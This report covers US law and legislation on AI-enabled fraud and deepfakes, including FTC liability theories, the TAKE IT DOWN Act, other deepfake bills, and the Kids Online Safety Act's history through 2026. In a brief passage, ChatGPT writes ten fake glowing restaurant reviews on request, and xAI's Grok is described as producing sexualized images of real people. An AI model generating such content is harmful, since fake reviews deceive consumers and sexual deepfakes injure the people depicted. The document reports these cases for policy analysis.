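Brookman proposed using existing law against AI tools whose main use is harmful. The FTC can act against a business practice that causes substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. The agency had already used this rule against Qchex, a website that let customers print checks on any bank account without proving that the account was theirs. Brookman's example of such an AI tool was Rytr, a writing service that the FTC had accused of generating detailed fake product reviews.

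General tools are harder to judge under this test. When Brookman asked ChatGPT for fake reviews of a Washington restaurant, it wrote ten glowing ones, but it also has many legitimate uses, and nobody can anticipate every way to abuse it. Brookman thought its developer should block obvious abuses where the cost was reasonable, but he did not want companies to be automatically liable for everything their customers did.

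Farid took a harder line, saying AI companies should answer for harms they "knew or should have known" were coming. He said a company that lets anyone clone a voice by ticking a box to claim permission should be "on the hook" for the result. He also wanted to hold search engines, payment companies and social media platforms responsible. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes that difficult because it protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

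In December 2025, the FTC, under Republican leadership, moved away from Brookman's position by setting aside its order against Rytr. It concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The main argument against that position is that a tool that can write false reviews can also help honest customers write true ones, and that whoever posts a false review should be responsible for it.

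The agency has been more willing to look at advertising. In 2024 it issued a rule banning the impersonation of businesses and government agencies, and in September 2026 it asked for public comment on updating the rule to deal with ad systems that may help impersonation scams spread.

Courts are considering a similar question about images. People depicted in sexualized pictures made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, have sued the company, and xAI has sued a user, according to Masnick (2026) in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

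### What happened at Westfield High School

Dorota Mani's daughter was 14 when boys at her New Jersey high school used AI to make sexually explicit images of her and other girls. The school told the family it could do little because it had no AI policy and there was no state or federal law. A lawyer said much the same. Mani confirmed to Sullivan that the punishment was a suspension of about a day, and said the boys still represented the school in sports.

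Mani did not entirely accept the school's explanation. She said that every school has a code of conduct and that the administration decides how to apply it. She wanted schools to teach students about AI and its misuse, and she wanted a federal law that would leave schools without an excuse.

Mani supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly because it would let victims get images removed. Lawsuits are expensive, and some victims do not want to take part in a criminal case. She described a Texas family that had spent eight months asking Snapchat to remove images of their daughter. Snapchat removed them about 24 hours after Cruz contacted the company. Mani's family had never seen the images in their own case, so they might have had nothing to point to in a removal request.

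### The five bills

Hickenlooper named five bipartisan bills at the hearing, none of them mainly about fraud, and said he hoped to see them "passed into law in the coming weeks". The full Commerce Committee had approved four of them in July 2024 but had not yet considered the fifth, the COPIED Act.

| Bill | Main purpose | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Make the federal AI Safety Institute permanent and have it write voluntary standards | Lapsed in January 2025 |
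| VET AI Act | Write guidelines for checking AI companies' claims | Lapsed; reintroduced in July 2025 but not passed |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Require disclosure of AI-generated content and reports on high-impact systems | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| COPIED Act | Set provenance standards and protect creators | Lapsed; reintroduced in April 2025 but not passed |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Ban the publication of intimate images without consent and require platforms to remove them | Lapsed; reintroduced in January 2025 and signed on May 19, 2025 |

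*Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams*, by the law firm Mintz, suggested at the time that Republicans might prefer to wait until they controlled both chambers before passing legislation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came closest to passing before then. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it in time. Its sponsors, Cruz and Klobuchar, reintroduced it in the new Congress. The Senate passed it in February 2025, and the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2.

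### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or a realistic deepfake. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Hickenlooper told the hearing that the bill would also ban creating such images, but the offence covers publishing them and threatening to do so. The criminal ban took effect immediately, according to the IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals.

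Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process, which works as follows:

1. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request. It identifies the image and states in good faith that its publication was not consensual.
2. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.
3. If the platform does not act, the person can complain to the FTC, which can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

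The duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to those that regularly publish intimate images without consent, according to the National Law Review.

Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected to the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process, warning that people could use it against lawful material such as journalism or consensual adult content. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving an image up but are protected if they remove a legal one in good faith. With only 48 hours to decide, a small platform may simply delete whatever someone reports. Unlike the similar removal process in US copyright law, the Act gives users no way to contest a removal and sets no penalty for people who knowingly make false claims.

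The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of image-based abuse, signed a letter for the November 2024 hearing in support of the bill. By the time Congress passed it, the group still welcomed the criminal ban but feared that the removal process could be misused. President Trump added to these fears in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

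Cruz and Klobuchar replied that they had written the bill narrowly to protect lawful speech. It covers only intimate images, and a deepfake counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. It also makes exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement and medical treatment. This defends the criminal ban better than the removal process, because only the ban requires that an image not be a matter of public concern. The FTC (2026) said people can use the complaint site to report platforms that fail to remove images or have no removal process, but it mentioned no way to report a wrongful removal.

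### Enforcement so far

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of their duties. On May 20, 2026, the day after enforcement began, it sent warnings to 12 "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photos. The FTC (2026) said they appeared to be breaking the law by offering victims no way to request removal. The agency did not publicly name the services, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), and it told them that its letter was not a formal finding of a violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked the public to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline.

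In September 2026, James Strahler became the first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act and received 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for publishing a single deepfake.

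The Act does not ban nudify tools themselves. Minnesota has tried to ban them, and xAI sued to block the state's law in July 2026. The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) condemned the tools but argued in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that Minnesota had drafted its ban so broadly that it was probably unconstitutional.

### The other deepfake bills

Cantwell and Blackburn introduced the COPIED Act with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who was not on the committee. The bill would have NIST develop standards for provenance, watermarks and detection. Companies that offer AI generators would have to let users attach provenance information, and nobody could remove or falsify it to deceive people. Developers would need permission to train AI on work that carries such information, which is why the bill appeals to musicians, artists and news publishers.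 The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce these rules, and creators could sue.

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn and Klobuchar sponsor it with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. A singer could sue someone who released a song in a cloned version of her voice, or a company whose product was designed mainly to make unauthorized copies. Platforms would have to remove copies once notified, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. The bill would help less against a scam call that imitates a grandson's voice, because the family would first have to find the caller. The Judiciary Committee has jurisdiction over the bill, which its sponsors last reintroduced in April 2025.

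The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them. A 2022 law already allows such lawsuits over real intimate images. Victims could claim $150,000 in damages without proving a financial loss, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, led the bill, and Klobuchar was an original co-sponsor. It too falls under the Judiciary Committee. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not act. In January 2026 the Senate passed a new version, which also needed House approval.

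## How did the 2021 social media hearings lead to the Kids Online Safety Act, and where does it stand?

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require social media companies to take reasonable care that the design of their products does not harm children. Blumenthal and Blackburn wrote it after a series of hearings they led in 2021. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In 2026 the House passed a weaker bill of its own, and the full committee approved a new version of KOSA.

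The best-known hearings followed a leak of internal Facebook documents. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal (2021) used them to report that Facebook's own researchers had found that the company's Instagram app made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had given the documents to the newspaper and to Blumenthal's office.

### What the companies conceded and refused

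Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, testified by video on September 30, 2021. Klobuchar got her to acknowledge that she had known about the body image findings before the newspaper reported them. Davis listed changes the company had made, such as offering help to people who searched for eating disorder content, but could not say when it had made them. She also said Instagram had removed 600,000 accounts in three months for not meeting its minimum age of 13. Blackburn took the number as a sign of how many children were getting onto the platform.

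Davis said the research was "not a bombshell" and would not promise to release all of it. Facebook had published two reports the night before. When Ben Ray Luján asked for the underlying data without names, she said only that the company was looking for ways to release more. Facebook had paused work on an Instagram for children under 13, but she would not rule out like buttons or influencer marketing in it, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). She promised that Facebook would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to the Senate, but she did not rule out legal action over the documents.

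Haugen testified on October 5, and the subcommittee heard from Snap, TikTok and YouTube on October 26. Snap and TikTok had never testified before Congress. All three companies stressed their differences from Facebook, but Blumenthal told them this was no defense. Klobuchar asked Snap about dealers who used its app to sell teenagers counterfeit pills. Blackburn and Cruz asked whether TikTok's Chinese parent company could get Americans' data, and Cruz accused TikTok's witness of dodging questions. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the three companies to endorse his children's privacy bill. They praised its aims but did not fully support it.

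Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, appeared on December 8. He said Instagram would bring back a chronological feed and give parents new controls in 2022. He would not abandon the idea of an Instagram for younger children, and said only that children aged 10 to 12 would need a parent's consent to use it. He also denied that Instagram was addictive. Blackburn's staff had opened an account as a 15-year-old girl and found it public by default, although Instagram had said new teenage accounts would be private. Mosseri admitted that the company had not made accounts created on the web private by default. He proposed an industry body to set safety standards, which Blumenthal dismissed as more self-policing.

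### What Instagram's research measured

Instagram's researchers had used focus groups, diaries and surveys. The finding that drew the most attention came from a 2019 survey in six countries, with 22,410 participants according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*. It asked people which problems they had recently had and whether Instagram made those problems better or worse. These were the answers from teenage girls who said they had each problem:

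| Problem | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32% |

Senators and journalists often shortened the last row to "one in three teen girls". Facebook's head of research objected in Raychoudhury (2021), *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. The survey asked each person only a few of its questions, and fewer than 150 teenage girls answered those on body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, so the 32 percent represents fewer than 50 girls. Even with a random sample of 150, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, and Facebook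 said this sample did not represent Instagram's users.

A similar confusion affected the figures on suicide. Cruz cited the newspaper's figures of 13 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the United States for users who blamed Instagram for their wish to die. Those were percentages of teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts, not of all users. Davis said about 0.5 percent of teenagers connected such thoughts with Instagram.

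Davis was right that the survey could not show cause and effect. In notes on a second set of slides, Facebook wrote that the research recorded what participants believed and could not test whether social media affected their health. But the same limitation undercuts her main argument, which was that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem more often said Instagram helped than hurt. When Dan Sullivan asked whether she was claiming that Instagram reduced these problems, she replied that the research was not causal.

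Some of the other internal studies were larger. Blumenthal cited a December 2020 survey of more than 50,000 Facebook users, which found that teenagers, and women of all ages, had more trouble with body image and comparing their appearance to others' on Instagram. Blackburn said that 66 percent of teenage girls and 40 percent of boys on Instagram experienced "negative social comparison". The complaint about small samples doesn't apply to these studies, but they still don't show that Instagram caused the problems.

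Research from outside the companies was less alarming. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who had published a peer-reviewed study of 2,100 young people, told Michigan Public (2021) that decades of large studies on media and adolescent well-being had found mostly nothing. But an average effect close to zero can hide serious harm to a minority, and the companies held the data that could have identified that harm.

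### Haugen on ranking by engagement

Haugen's main argument was about engagement-based ranking, in which Facebook and Instagram predict which posts a user will click on, comment on or share, and show those first. She said extreme content gets more of these reactions, so the system ranks it higher. A girl who feels bad may turn to Instagram for comfort, look at posts about dieting and get more of them, which makes her feel worse and keeps her looking.

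She testified that Facebook had run its own test and confirmed that recommendations could lead a user from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia. Blumenthal's staff had run a similar test, opening an account as a 13-year-old girl and following a few accounts about extreme dieting and eating disorders. Within a day, Instagram recommended only accounts that promoted self-injury and eating disorders. Such tests are better evidence about the algorithm than the surveys because they record its recommendations rather than how people felt about them. But the staff's test began with harmful accounts, and neither test shows how many real teenagers follow the same path or become ill.

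Another volume of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023) records her testimony. She knew ranking systems well, having spent much of her career on them at Google, Pinterest and Facebook. But she told senators several times that she had not worked on children's safety and knew the research only from documents open to all Facebook employees.

Some of Haugen's inferences went too far. Davis had said that eight in ten teenagers had a neutral or positive experience on Instagram. Haugen replied that 20 percent of users "could be facing serious mental health issues", but a bad experience on an app is not a mental illness. She had stronger evidence in Facebook's figure for what it called problematic use. Five to six percent of 14-year-olds said both that they could not control their use and that it was harming their health or schoolwork. Haugen thought the true share was higher,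 because admitting this takes some self-awareness.

She wanted feeds in chronological order, a federal agency to oversee the companies, and a rule requiring them to publish their research after a year to 18 months. She also wanted Congress to make platforms liable for their ranking decisions by narrowing their protection under Section 230. She was wary of simply letting users turn off engagement ranking, because she thought many would choose the more addictive feed.

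### What the bill would require

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced KOSA in February 2022. The version they introduced in May 2025 has these main parts:

- **Who is covered:** social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that people under 17 use or are likely to use. Schools, libraries, news sites and email services are among the exceptions.
- **Duty of care:** companies must use reasonable care in designing features, to prevent and reduce certain foreseeable harms to minors. These are eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior; depression and anxiety linked to compulsive use; compulsive use itself; violence and severe harassment; sexual exploitation; the sale of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling; and financial harm from deceptive practices.
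- **Default settings:** minors get the most protective settings unless they or their parents change them. The settings limit who can contact them, hide their location and curb features such as autoplay. Minors can also opt out of personalized recommendations.
- **Parental tools:** parents can see and limit the time their children spend, restrict purchases and manage privacy settings. The tools are on by default for children under 13.
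- **Audits and reports:** large platforms, those with over 10 million monthly users in the United States, must publish a yearly report on risks to minors, based on an independent audit.
- **Enforcement:** the FTC enforces the whole bill. State attorneys general can enforce most of it but not the duty of care.

Several of these provisions address problems raised in 2021. The audits would make public some of what Davis declined to release, and the default settings address what Blackburn's staff found with their test account. The defaults also partly address Haugen's concern about the addictive feed, since a teenager would have to choose to loosen them. The bill would ban advertising drugs, alcohol and tobacco to minors. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, had shown the subcommittee test advertisements for a pill party and for anorexia that Facebook approved for teenage audiences.

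KOSA does not amend Section 230 or create a new agency. Early versions gave approved researchers access to companies' data, but the sponsors later replaced this with government-commissioned studies. They also left out a ban on like counts for children, which Markey had wanted. Haugen's documents weakened the case for that ban, because Instagram's research had found that hiding likes did little good while comments remained.

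### How the duty would apply to a recommendation feed

Suppose a video app ranks its suggestions by each user's predicted watch time. A 15-year-old who gave the app her real age watches some videos of healthy recipes, then lingers on one about fasting.

1. The feed shows her more diet videos because they hold her attention, and gradually more extreme ones.
2. The company tests the feed with 100 accounts set up as teenagers who like recipes. Within a week, 30 of them are getting mostly videos about extreme dieting. The company can now foresee the harm and knows that its feed contributes to it.
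3. It has to take reasonable steps. It could limit how many diet videos appear in a row, stop ranking minors' feeds by watch time, or turn off personalized suggestions for them by default.
4. It repeats the test, and the number falls from 30 to 3. The company has a good defense even though some teenagers will still see such videos, because the duty requires reasonable care and not perfect results.
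5. If the company had instead filed the first test away, the FTC could sue and use the test as evidence.

The girl could still search for videos about fasting, because the bill protects anything a minor deliberately looks for. But to limit diet videos in its suggestions, the company has to decide which videos count as diet videos, and a cautious company might also hide videos by people describing their recovery from anorexia. Putting the feed in chronological order would avoid that problem, but users would spend less time watching.

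### Objections, revisions and the 2024 vote

Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that companies afraid of being sued would remove lawful material. LGBTQ groups feared that a hostile state attorney general could claim that information about gender identity made children anxious or depressed. Such a claim seemed plausible because the 2022 bill required platforms to act in minors' "best interests" and described harms broadly.

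The full committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2022 and again in July 2023. The sponsors made the main changes in February 2024, when they tied the bill's duty of care to design features such as autoplay and recommendations and ended state attorneys general's power to enforce it. Several LGBTQ groups, including GLAAD and the Trevor Project, dropped their opposition. In 2025 the sponsors added a clause that forbids enforcement based on the viewpoint of users' speech. These changes work well for features like autoplay, which operate the same way whatever the video is about, but less well for recommendations, where design and content are hard to separate.

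On July 30, 2024, the Senate voted on a package that combined KOSA with Markey's privacy bill. The existing children's privacy law, which Markey wrote in 1998, protects only children under 13. His update would extend it to those under 17, ban the use of their personal data to target ads at them, and let them have their data deleted. The package also included a bill by Thune, which he had promoted at the Haugen hearing, to let users of any age switch to a feed that does not rely on data collected about them. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and the Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee voted against the package.

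A House committee approved a narrower version in September 2024, but Republican leaders said they were still worried about free speech. In December the sponsors agreed on further changes with X, Elon Musk's social media company, which then endorsed the bill. Speaker Mike Johnson did not bring it to a vote, and it lapsed in January 2025.

### The rival bills of 2026

By 2026, pressure was also coming from the courts. In *Written Testimony*, Lanier (2026) told Blackburn's Judiciary subcommittee in May about trying the first social media addiction case decided in the United States, against Meta (formerly Facebook) and Google.

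The House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, on June 29 by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill passed with 11 votes to spare. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It also includes parental controls for games, messaging and AI chatbots, and privacy protections for minors, but it has no duty of care. In the video app example, the question would be whether the company had a reasonable policy, and Roll Call did not list eating disorders among the harms.

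Blackburn, Blumenthal and Cantwell opposed the House bill. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that it would help social media companies defend themselves in court by confirming that they had no duty to design safe products. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the final text, replied that it was "a floor, not the ceiling". An earlier draft had gone further in overriding state laws, but his compromise let states keep or pass stricter ones, including a duty of care, as KOSA also would. Under the House bill, children in states without stricter laws would have only the weaker federal rule.

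Free speech groups thought even the House bill went too far. Joe Mullin of the EFF warned that a platform with special duties toward users it "knows" are minors will have to find out who they are, probably by checking identity documents or scanning faces. KOSA raises the same problem. It does not require age verification, as its sponsors point out, but a company that could be penalized for misjudging a user's age has a reason to check anyway. Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* (2026) reported that objections to age checks continued in August.

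The full committee unanimously approved KOSA and three other bills on August 5, 2026, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). The package would also make companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic protect the privacy of children who use their chatbots and offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's access and use. These accounts would do little for a child who opens a separate account with a false age, a difficulty that also affects the rest of the package.

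*Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reported that the vote sent KOSA to the Senate floor. That vote is the latest action known as of early December. The two chambers still have to agree on whether companies should have a duty of care. If they do not pass the same text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse, and Blumenthal will need a new Republican partner because Blackburn is leaving the Senate.
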